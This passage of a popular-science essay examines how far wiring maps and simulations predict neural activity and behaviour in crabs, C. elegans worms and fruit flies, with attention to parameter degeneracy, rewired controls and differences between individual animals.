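3. When the burst ends, the silenced neurons rebound and start to fire. LP recovers first, partly because most of its inhibition comes through fast synapses and wears off sooner.
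4. The PY neurons recover later. They inhibit LP, which stops firing, and then AB bursts again.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured this rhythm in ganglia from 99 lobsters, which have nearly the same circuit as crabs. A cycle lasted 1.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds. LP started firing 53 per cent of the way through the cycle on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. According to *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, this relative timing varies about as much between crabs as between cycles in one crab. An observer can therefore predict the order in which neurons will fire in an animal they have never seen, and roughly when in the cycle each will start, but can predict the length of the cycle less well.

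### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set its neurons and synapses to produce this rhythm. Their simplified model had one neuron for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for PY. They chose five versions of the AB/PD neuron, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their ion channels, the pores that let electric current through a neuron's membrane. Seven synapses connected the neurons. Four could take five strengths and three could take six, from zero to strong enough to almost fix the receiving neuron's voltage.

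There are 150 ways to choose the neurons and 135,000 ways to choose the synapses, which makes 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating them all took the team several months on a cluster of computers. In about 4 million, or 20 per cent, the three neurons fired in the right order. A stricter test required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to lie within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, passed.

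These circuits had very little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals. Two of the circuits produced almost identical rhythms although every value the team plotted for them differed by at least a factor of three. Prinz and colleagues then narrowed the target by picking three circuits and looking for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207, and most synapses still ranged from zero to the maximum.

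Anyone who knows the parameters of one of these model circuits can find its rhythm by running the model, but the parameters cannot be worked out from the rhythm alone. The wiring diagram does not determine whether a circuit produces the rhythm, because all 20 million circuits have the same diagram (apart from synapses set to zero) and most of them do not produce it. Even circuits with identical synapse strengths can produce very different rhythms if their neurons have different channels.

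In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations is suitable for finding out how variable real circuits are. A model can allow combinations that never occur in crabs. Hormones and other chemicals, called neuromodulators, also alter the real circuit, and Prinz and her colleagues had themselves acknowledged that many of their model circuits might fail if they had to work under all of these influences.

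Experiments on living neurons support part of the conclusion. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) connected crab neurons to a simulated neuron through artificial synapses of adjustable strength. Neurons with different properties could produce similar rhythms, given suitable synapses. A 2026 modelling paper, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, used simpler circuits produced by simulated evolution. The circuits' rhythms were closely alike, but seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

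### Crabs that differ when conditions change

Degeneracy means that many different parameter settings produce the same observed behaviour. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that this happens partly because a circuit usually has far more parameters than its behaviour has measurable features. The paper also points out that disturbing a circuit can expose differences that its normal behaviour hides.

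Temperature is a useful disturbance because it affects every channel and synapse, but by different amounts. Crabs also experience large temperature changes in the sea. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, warmed ganglia from the crab *Cancer borealis*. Between 7 and 23°C the rhythm sped up greatly, but each neuron kept its place in the cycle, consistently across crabs. Above 23°C the relative timing of the neurons varied more from animal to animal. At extreme temperatures circuits lost their rhythm, but it returned when they cooled. Ganglia from crabs kept in cold water for at least three weeks produced less regular rhythms in the heat than those from crabs kept in warm water.

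Acidity had a similar effect. In *Two Central Pattern Generators from the Crab, Cancer borealis, Respond Robustly and Differentially to Extreme Extracellular pH*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) varied the liquid around the ganglion from acid (pH 5.5) to alkaline (pH 10.4). The rhythm generally survived between pH 6.1 and 8.8. Outside that range, responses varied considerably between animals, and the researchers thought this was probably because similar rhythms had come from different sets of channels.

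For example, suppose a neuron's activity depends on the difference between an inward and an outward current. In one crab these are 5 and 3 units, and in another they are 20 and 18, so the difference is 2 in both. Suppose also that warming increases the inward current by 50 per cent and the outward current by 20 per cent. The difference becomes 7.5 − 3.6 = 3.9 in the first crab and 30 − 21.6 = 8.4 in the second. If you had measured only the difference at the original temperature, you could not have told the two neurons apart, however precise your measurement.

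A circuit's behaviour under familiar conditions therefore does not determine its behaviour under new ones. A behavioural model can be accurate and calibrated for every crab at 15°C and still provide no basis for predicting which of them will fail at 28°C. A mechanistic model has the same limitation if the modeller chose its parameters only because they reproduced the normal rhythm. To predict what a particular crab's circuit will do in the heat, an observer has to measure its channels and synapses, or disturb the circuit in other ways and see how it responds.

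### What a wiring map and a few recordings can determine

Researchers can rarely measure every channel in every neuron. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how far a connectome can make up for the missing measurements. They simulated a "teacher" network, which stands for the real nervous system, and trained a "student" network to imitate it. The student has the same connections as the teacher, but its neurons start with different properties, such as how strongly they respond to a given input. Training changes only these properties.

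If the student learns only to perform the teacher's task, its internal activity often still differs from the teacher's. A chain of two neurons shows why. Neuron B receives the input and sends its output to neuron C, whose output is the behaviour. In the teacher, B doubles what it receives and C triples it, so the chain multiplies the input by six. A student in which B triples and C doubles has the same wiring and the same behaviour. But if an experimenter adds one unit to C's input, the teacher's output rises by three and the student's by two.

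Recording B from the teacher removes the ambiguity. It shows that B doubles its input, so C must triple its input to produce the overall factor of six. Recording C would have added nothing, because its output was already known. In larger networks, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recording a small subset of neurons can be enough to make the student's remaining neurons match the teacher's. Their theory can also be used to choose the most useful neurons to record.

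This works best when the teacher's activity consists of a few patterns that many neurons share. The number of recordings needed then depends mainly on the number of patterns, so even a large network may need only a few recordings. The connectome is essential because a student whose connections aren't fixed by it can match every recorded neuron and still get the others wrong.

The method also assumes that the map is accurate, that neurons influence one another only through the connections on it, and that the student's equations have the right form. Even if all of this holds, two sets of neuron properties may produce the same activity during the recorded task and different activity during another, as with crabs in warm water. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that result from simulations of the crab's circuit, so the properties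 a connectome leaves out may matter more there than the synapses it includes.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists can identify each one by name in every individual. In 1986, John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete connectome, traced from electron microscope images of thin slices. It was pieced together from five worms, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The slices came from dead animals and could show only where signals might pass, but many researchers hailed the connectome as a blueprint for the flow of signals through the brain.

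In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in living worms to find out where signals do pass. They bred worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, so that a brief, narrow beam could switch on one neuron at a time. The neurons also contained a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and coloured markers that showed which neuron was which. The team held each worm still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron for up to about half a second and recorded how the others responded.

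Using 113 worms, the researchers measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, or about 6 per cent, when one neuron was stimulated, the other responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. The response could travel by any route, so these pairs are not necessarily directly connected. The shortest path between the two neurons on the wiring map averaged 2.1 steps.

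The map predicted some of this. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart. But a large share of directly connected pairs passed an equally strict test for *not* responding. The team also built a simulation from the connectome, using synapse counts as connection strengths and estimating whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory from the genes that the neurons use. When they stimulated the simulated neurons, the responses matched the real ones less closely than if they had given every pair the average response.

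The mismatch between the map and the signals extends beyond individual pairs to the overall organisation. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, looked for modules, groups of neurons with more links among themselves than to the rest. In a talk on this work, *Network architecture of neural signaling in C. elegans*, Dvali reported that the signalling network has six modules at the coarsest level, and that their boundaries do not line up with those of the anatomical modules. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* mentions one exception, the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The neurons with the most anatomical connections are also mostly different from those with the most signalling connections, so someone who used the connectome to pick out the worm's most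 influential neurons would choose many of the wrong ones.

### Why the wiring and the signals disagree

Neurons can also signal without synapses, by releasing chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped which neurons could signal to each other this way. This "wireless" network has more connections per neuron, on average, than the network of synapses.

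Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters with mutant worms that are poor at releasing neuropeptides. Fewer pairs of neurons responded to each other in the mutants, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the anatomy, though the match was still poor. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, and considered this a minimum.

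A connectome also leaves out the sign and strength of many connections. The genes of one sensory neuron, AFD, suggest that it inhibits its partner AIY through one chemical, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a neuropeptide. The simulation improved when the team fitted the signs and strengths to the measured responses instead of estimating them, but it still matched those responses poorly because the team allowed no new connections.

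A neuron's influence may also depend on the worm's internal state, such as hunger or arousal. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded many neurons in behaving worms and found that some neurons' activity represents different things in different states. A synapse that appeared inactive in a motionless worm might therefore matter at another time.

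Part of the disagreement could come from the experiment or the simulation. The mutant worms moved at less than a fifth of normal speed even before the researchers held them still, and the simulation's assumptions about timing may be wrong. But neither problem easily explains why neurons responded strongly to RID in normal worms and much less in the mutants.

The connectome plays a larger role in a later model. Matthew Creamer and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), fitted a model to part of the stimulation recordings and used it to infer the rest. They allowed one neuron to influence another directly only where the worm has a synapse between them. The model captured responses between connected neurons and, through indirect routes in the network, between neurons with no direct synapse. It performed poorly when the team removed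 this restriction, and when they scrambled the wiring. The scrambled version, called a rewired control, tests whether the exact connections matter.

These results fit the theory of students and teachers fairly well, since the worm's connectome predicts little by itself but becomes useful in combination with recordings. The results leave open how much signalling occurs outside synapses. Creamer told The Transmitter that such signalling might be a small part of the total and still be very important for particular connections. A flexible model could also attribute a signal sent outside synapses to an indirect path of synapses that happens to fit the data. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, suggested checking the model on a part of the nervous system whose pathways researchers already understand, such as the sensory system.

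### One stimulus and many responses

A worm would be hard to predict on a particular occasion even with a perfect map of its neurons' average responses. In most pairs of neurons in the atlas, the second neuron responded to only some stimulations of the first, and sometimes an excitatory effect became inhibitory.

Gordus and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback from Network States Generates Variability in a Probabilistic Olfactory Circuit*, traced variation in worms' responses to an odour to the state of a small network of neurons. They gave worms the same odour repeatedly. The neurons that detect the odour responded quickly and reliably every time, but AIB, a neuron they connect to, responded after a delay that varied from trial to trial. AIB belongs to a network with two other types of neuron, RIM and AVA, and its response depended on which of them were active when the odour arrived. When the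 researchers artificially put the network into certain states, both AIB and the worm responded more reliably.

An observer who knows only the odour can give only a probability for AIB's response, like someone who knows the table for Turing's wheel but not the wheel's position. If she also records AIB, RIM and AVA just before the odour arrives, she can predict the response more accurately. Some randomness may remain even then, but much of what looked like noise came from the state of these three neurons, which nobody had recorded.

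Worms also differ from one another in lasting ways. Laboratory worms are usually genetically identical because they can fertilise themselves, and researchers raise them on the same food at the same temperature. In *Neuromodulatory Control of Long-Term Behavioral Patterns and Individuality across Development*, Stern, Kirst and Bargmann (2017) filmed such worms continuously from hatching to adulthood and found that some roamed more than others through successive stages of development. In *Connectomes across Development Reveal Principles of Brain Maturation*, Witvliet and colleagues (2021) mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages and found that each brain's wiring was partly unique. According to *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023), researchers still disagree considerably about how much worms vary.

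This affects any work that combines data from many animals, including the atlas. Suppose a behaviour requires two parameters whose product is 12. One worm has 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. The averages are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so a model built from them would behave like neither worm. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) found the same problem with realistic model neurons in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. Measuring a worm's state just before a test doesn't solve the problem, because the observer also needs to know that worm's parameters.

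### What worm simulations reproduce

Researchers have tried to simulate the worm for more than 25 years. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University described a virtual worm that backed away from a poke on the head. The team knew the wiring but not the strengths of the connections, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. Because of degeneracy, many different sets of values could have produced that response, so getting it right gave little reason to trust the model's response to anything else.

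OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a good model of the worm's muscles and of how its body pushes against its surroundings. According to Asterisk, it has made little progress on the brain in the past decade because the necessary data do not exist. David Dalrymple, who ran a parallel project, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012.

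More recent simulations rely less on guesswork but cover only parts of the worm's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrative Data-Driven Model Simulating C. elegans Brain, Body and Environment Interactions*, connected a simulation of 136 neurons to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. The simulated worm zigzagged towards a source of attraction as real worms do. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) models the neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. More than a hundred other neurons feed signals to this core group, and with realistic inputs the model switches direction at seemingly random times, with statistics close to those of real recordings. In the version published in December 2025, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the researchers also stimulated the core neurons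 one at a time to produce a map they could compare with the signal atlas.

The second model predicts the statistics of switching but cannot predict when a given worm will next reverse. Neither simulation covers all of the worm's behaviour, which includes feeding, egg-laying, mating and learning.

### What would be enough to simulate the whole worm

Haspel and colleagues, including Kording of the microprocessor study, argue that OpenWorm failed for lack of the right experiments. They consider it essentially impossible to work out how neurons affect each other from behaviour, or even from recordings of undisturbed brains, because too many different settings fit the data. They cite Prinz and her colleagues as evidence. In their view, a simulation needs a rule for each neuron and muscle cell that gives its output for any combination of inputs, including inputs that arrive outside synapses. The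 rules need not describe a neuron's channels or chemistry. A computer could then run all the rules together, connected to a model of the body and its surroundings.

They propose to find these rules by stimulating neurons in many combinations, because a neuron's response to two inputs together may not be predictable from its response to each alone. The atlas was built by stimulating only one neuron at a time. They would breed worms in which a random few neurons respond to light, so that a flash would test a different combination in each animal. They would then use machine learning to fit a rule to each neuron.

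They estimate that this would take about 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recording, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. One automated microscope could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so the recordings would take less than two years. That is only about three times the atlas's recording time of at most 75 hours, though the proposal requires faster imaging of the whole body. Haspel and colleagues stress that the estimate is very uncertain, because nobody knows how complicated a worm neuron's rule is. If a neuron's output depends on a long history of inputs, the experiments would need far more data. The researchers also leave out learning and other processes too slow to observe in recordings of a few minutes.

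Opinions differ on how to tell whether a worm simulation has succeeded. The essay in Asterisk, whose author is working on such a simulation, proposes that a simulated worm starting in the same condition as a real one should behave as the real one does, respond in the same way to a poke or a light, and keep doing so without its errors building up. Small errors about a worm's state could make this impossible for long forecasts, even with a correct model. Haspel and colleagues would instead create hundreds of simulated worms, with neuron rules drawn from the measured range, and check that their behaviour varies as much as that of hundreds of real worms. A simulation could pass this second test and give well-calibrated probabilities for what worms do without letting its users predict which way a particular worm will turn next.

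## The fruit fly: from wiring diagram to behaviour

The worm's wiring map predicted little until researchers combined it with recordings from living neurons. The map of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has predicted more, although a fly's brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the whole worm. Several teams have built simulations from the fly map, and some have checked the predictions in living flies. Flies are convenient for these tests because biologists can breed strains in which light switches one type of neuron on or off.

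### From synapse counts to electrical pulses

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain map. The connectome gave them the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Software had already predicted from electron microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and the team used this to decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partners. Every neuron in the simulation follows the same rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

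1. A neuron without input rests at −52 millivolts.
2. When a neuron fires, each of its partners receives an input 1.8 milliseconds later. The input is 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, positive if the sender is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.
3. The input fades within several milliseconds. Meanwhile it pulls the partner's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards rest.
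4. A neuron whose voltage passes −45 millivolts fires, returns to −52, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

If v is the voltage, g the total input and time runs in milliseconds, the third step is

20 dv/dt = −52 − v + g,  5 dg/dt = −g.

Under these equations, a single incoming pulse raises the voltage by at most about 0.043 millivolts per synapse, because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so one pulse can fire a resting neuron only through a connection of at least about 160 synapses. Most connections are far weaker, so a neuron usually needs many inputs at nearly the same time to fire.

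Shiu and colleagues took all of these numbers from earlier research except the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, which they chose themselves. No neurons fire in the simulation until somebody stimulates it.

### Tests on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 shuffled versions.

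The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The simulation predicted that stimulating 11 of these types would activate MN9, and in living flies 10 of the 11 made the proboscis extend. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four did have one. The simulation was right about 101 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent, so the overall accuracy makes the model look better than it is. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive, since only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

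Altogether, Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions by experiment, and 91 per cent agreed with the results. Without the test of 106 types, 84 per cent agreed.

Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Researchers had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons help attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the simulation these neurons inhibited MN9. The inhibition was too weak to cancel a strong sugar signal, whereas neurons that detect bitter tastes could cancel it completely. Experiments on living flies confirmed both results.

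Running the simulation can also give a better answer than reading the map. Flies groom their antennae when sensory neurons detect a disturbance there. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated the grooming neuron, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. Someone who only counted synapses would probably have expected both groups to activate it. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the grooming neuron. When the team silenced those three in the simulation, the second group became effective at activating it, but they have not yet tried this in a fly.

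Most of the model's errors have recognisable causes. A neuron named Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis but had no such effect in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which would release a third neuron from inhibition. This can't happen in the simulation, where all the neurons start silent. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The team also thought the simulated firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, so they mostly predicted which neurons would respond and what silencing them would do.

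### Fitting the unknown parameters to a task

A different approach is to infer the missing numbers from a circuit's function. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the brain that detects visual motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that neurons of the same type share properties, which left only 734 unknown parameters: how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a synapse between each pair of connected types.

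The team then trained the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, adjusting only those 734 numbers and a separate decoder that turns the network's activity into a motion estimate. They used no recordings of neurons. After training 50 versions from different starting values, they compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier experimental studies.

Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Biologists knew the preference of 32 types, and the typical response across the trained networks was correct for all of them. The networks also correctly predicted that the types called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion and that the neurons feeding into them have no direction preference. With the real wiring but random parameters, the networks still predicted preferences for brightening or dimming well, but they predicted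 direction preferences badly. Predicting direction therefore required training. It also required the real wiring, because networks that had only a summary of which types connect to which made poor predictions even after training.

Networks that perform the task about equally well can still differ in how individual neurons respond. One subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 networks it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in a third group neither. The three groups had nearly the same average error on the task (5.297, 5.316 and 5.357). Recording T4c in a living fly would let researchers discard the networks that got it wrong, and the remaining ones would also be right about two of T4c's input neurons. A few recordings helped the student networks in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory in the same way.

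Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, examined all 50 networks and found larger disagreements. The preferred directions of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes were within 45 degrees of those in real flies in 190 of 400 cases, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The ten best-ranked networks did better on a similar test, at 51 of 80. Silencing T4 and T5 badly disrupted the motion estimates of 40 networks but had little effect on two, so someone studying just one network might draw the wrong conclusion about which neurons matter.

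Dhawan also tested the networks on an illusion, a stationary pattern of gradual and abrupt changes in brightness that makes flies turn. This response depends on T4 and T5. He predicted that at least 35 of the 50 networks would signal motion in the direction the flies turn. Only three did so for one version of the pattern, and a different three for its mirror image. The networks had learned to estimate real motion, and their training did not require them to reproduce the fly's mistakes.

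### A brain and nerve cord without further tuning

A brain map alone can't show how signals reach the legs, because the neurons that drive the legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues used a newer map that covers both the brain and the nerve cord of a single female (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, preprint, October 2026). Their simulation has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept every parameter at the value Shiu and colleagues had published.

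The team first tested 15 pathways whose role in the animal was already known. In each test they stimulated one group of neurons and measured the response of a target. A pathway passed if the target responded, the response fell by more than half in a rewired control, and the result met a criterion based on the animal's behaviour. The team wrote down the criteria before running the tests. The rewired control kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections, and the sign and strength of its outgoing ones, but connected it to random partners.

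| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Met every criterion (7) | Sugar activates MN9; bitter suppresses it; two tests in which neurons that detect approaching objects activate the giant fibre, an escape neuron; two kinds of steering neuron; a neuron type that triggers grooming with the front legs |
| Worked only with an addition to the model (3) | The giant fibre's link to the jump muscle's motor neuron; another steering neuron; a neuron for forward walking, whose effect had the wrong sign |
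| Could not be judged (1) | A neuron type that makes flies walk backwards |
| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs; one type of looming detector by itself at the standard stimulation; two other types of visual neuron |

The giant fibre failed to activate the jump muscle's motor neuron because the connectome records only chemical synapses, of which these two cells share 13. In living flies they also share an electrical synapse, a direct contact that lets current pass between cells. When Minnick and colleagues added a strong enough connection by hand, the pathway worked.

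The steering results show a problem with the silent starting state. In a living fly, the steering neuron DNa02 turns the animal towards its own side by shortening the strides of the legs there. In the simulation, the legs had no ongoing activity for DNa02 to reduce, and it increased their drive instead. The team counted a stronger drive on the stimulated side as a pass for both kinds of steering neuron, so these results are among the seven passes. In a simulated body, however, a stronger drive on that side turns the fly the wrong way. When every neuron received weak random input, DNa02 did reduce the drive on its own side, but the effect fell just short of the threshold the team had set.

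Despite these problems, the tests suggest that a pathway works if it supplies a large enough share of its target neuron's input synapses. Every pathway onto an identified neuron worked at some level of stimulation if it supplied at least 2 per cent of that neuron's input synapses, and the seven that supplied 0.03 per cent or less never did. An observer could use this rule as a shortcut, counting synapses instead of running the simulation. The exact boundary depends on the synapse strength used in the model, and nobody has yet tested whether the rule holds generally in living flies.

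The worst mismatch involved smell. Odour signals travel through a relay called the antennal lobe to the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body, the fly's main centre for learning about smells. In living flies, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells. In the simulation, two odours with no receptors in common each activated 68 per cent, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both.

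This happened because some excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe formed a loop that sustained its own activity after the odour had gone. In real flies, these neurons exert much of their effect through electrical synapses, and inhibition is stronger overall. Reducing the excitatory neurons' output to 15 per cent of the original lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 6.1 per cent. But the team chose this reduction to match measurements from flies, so the adjusted network no longer shows what the wiring predicts without tuning.

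### A simulated fly in search of odours

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body and placed it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. Every 50 milliseconds, the program converted the odour and any approaching objects into sensory neuron firing, ran the network, and used its output to move the legs. The team ran 20 simulated flies with the same connectome but different random input.

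The flies reached an average of 30.25 of the 32 sources, or 95 per cent. Flies with rewired connections reached 5.80, or 18 per cent, and flies without a mushroom body reached 3.45. A random walk at the same speed reached 2.20.

The gap is large, but the network's task was easy. The team wrote a rule that compared the odour on the fly's left and right and calculated how sharply to turn. The program then multiplied the turn by the network's valence, which is the activity of output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. The total activity of the mushroom body's output neurons varied only from 153.7 to 154.9 pulses per step between runs.

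When the team replaced the valence with a constant in a smaller arena, rewired flies reached an average of 2.55 of 3 sources, up from 0.10, and flies without a mushroom body reached all three. The real wiring therefore seems to have contributed mainly a steady signal to approach. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes which way to turn.

Another test shows how much the behaviour depended on sensory input. The team recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them in flies that started 30 degrees off course and could not respond to their senses. These flies reached 2 per cent of the odour sources, compared with 94 per cent for flies that started from the same angle and could sense the odour. Even a complete record of what a nervous system did on one occasion poorly predicts what would work in slightly different conditions.

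The team also added a form of learning in which a punishment signal weakened the Kenyon cells' connections to some output neurons. Before training, all 20 flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. But in the original network, punishment without the odour had the same effect, because the Kenyon cells were active all the time. The flies learned to connect the odour with the punishment only in the version with reduced excitation in the antennal lobe.

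### How the choice of parameters can reverse a result

In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) compared the wiring of a fly larva's brain with 1,000 rewired versions, using a simplified model with no fitted neuron properties. The overall strength of the response was nearly the same in all of them. But when only a few input neurons were active, activity spread to about a fifth of the network with the real wiring, compared with about two thirds in the rewired versions. Therianos claimed these results only for the model, not for living larvae.

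Comparisons like this become harder to interpret when a model's performance depends on unmeasured parameters. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026), a November preprint, distinguishes three ways to choose these parameters. Suppose one property of the neurons is unknown and could be low or high. If it is low, a model with the real wiring scores 90 on some task and one with shuffled wiring scores 60. If it is high, the real wiring scores 50 and the shuffled wiring 70.

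- **Tune on the real wiring, then reuse the values.** A researcher picks the low value because the real wiring works well there. The real wiring wins by 30.
- **Tune each wiring separately.** The real wiring does best with the low value and the shuffled wiring with the high one. The real wiring wins by 20.
- **Tune each separately, but only within the range that measurements allow.** If experiments show that the property is high in real flies, the shuffled wiring wins by 20.

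Liu found a case like this in a model of the mushroom body that learns whether each of 60 odours signals reward or punishment. He shuffled the Kenyon cells' outputs across three subtypes of these cells, and separately tested what happens when reward and punishment signals no longer reach different output neurons. The table gives the advantage of the real wiring in the share of odours the model remembers correctly:

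| Feature of the real wiring | Reused values | Separate tuning | Separate tuning within measured range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells' outputs | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Separate reward and punishment signals | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |

The result for the Kenyon cells' outputs depends on what share of the active cells belongs to the α′β′ subtype. The real wiring does better in the comparison when that share is below about 15 per cent and worse when it is above about 22 per cent. α′β′ cells are easier to excite than other Kenyon cells, so for the last column Liu assumed only that their share of the active cells is higher than 17.7 per cent, their share of all Kenyon cells.

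Recordings give a more precise value. An odour activates about 30 per cent of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10 per cent of the 1,771 cells of the second subtype and 7 per cent of the 2,489 cells of the third. The α′β′ cells therefore make up about 275 of the 626 active cells, or 44 per cent. When their share was close to this, the model with the real wiring performed near chance and met Liu's standard for learning in only one of 120 parameter settings. Real flies do learn, so something is wrong with the model, and the comparison can't show whether the fly's wiring is good or bad for this task.

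Separate pathways for reward and punishment remained an advantage under all three methods. In the fly's internal compass, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons and marks the direction the fly is facing. The compass's wiring was an advantage under the first two methods. In darkness, the patch persisted in 42 per cent of 400 parameter settings with the real wiring, and never with full rewiring. When each version was tuned separately, the real compass still had a memory score of 0.88, while the others scored less than 0.29. Liu did not have the independent measurements needed to apply the third method to the compass.

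Liu also tested the first method on a case where he knew the answer, by rotating all the connections in Lappalainen and colleagues' motion network by 180 degrees. With a suitable decoder, the rotated network can estimate motion almost as well as the original. But under the first method, which kept the original network's parameters and decoder, it did worse than a network whose connections he had scrambled in space, in all 50 trained versions.

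According to Minnick and colleagues, Shiu's team chose the synapse strength so that sugar would activate MN9 in the real network. Their shuffled networks used the same value, and so did Minnick's rewired flies. The mushroom body was almost silent in the rewired flies, but a different value might have made it active. The 95 and 18 per cent figures show that parameters suited to the real wiring don't suit the rewired network, but not that no parameters would. Shiu and colleagues' successful predictions about living flies are more secure, because they don't depend on a comparison with shuffled wiring.

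### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Realistic behaviour can also come from parts of a simulation that have nothing to do with the wiring. Minnick and colleagues mention that other researchers connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. Although worms have no legs, the body walked like a fly because a separate artificial network had learned to convert the worm's neural activity into leg movements that copied those of real flies.

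The worm's wiring contains no plan for walking on six legs. The artificial network learned to produce the walking, and it needed only sufficiently varied activity as input, which a random network could probably have supplied too. Someone who saw only the walking might have taken it as evidence that the simulated brain was accurate. Minnick and colleagues avoided a trained converter for this reason, though their handwritten rule for turning towards odours also produced much of the behaviour. A better test is to stimulate or silence particular neurons in the simulation and check whether the same change has the same effect in the animal, as Shiu and colleagues did.

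### Differences between flies

A researcher comparing the connectomes of two flies has to separate real differences between the animals from differences in how people and software traced the neurons. Liu cites work by Yad and Nabila, who found that in the compass circuit the tracing differences can be as large as the real ones and can stop a trained model from working. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, the average Kenyon cell has about 37 outgoing synapses, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly. The makers of the newer map warn that their software can miss some types of connection.

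Flies also differ in behaviour for reasons that neither genes nor upbringing explain. Sean Buchanan, Jamey Kain and Benjamin de Bivort reported in 2015 that individual flies prefer to turn left or right while exploring and keep this preference for life. The preference appears even in inbred strains whose members are almost genetically identical, and the offspring of two parents that prefer the left are no more likely than other flies to prefer it.

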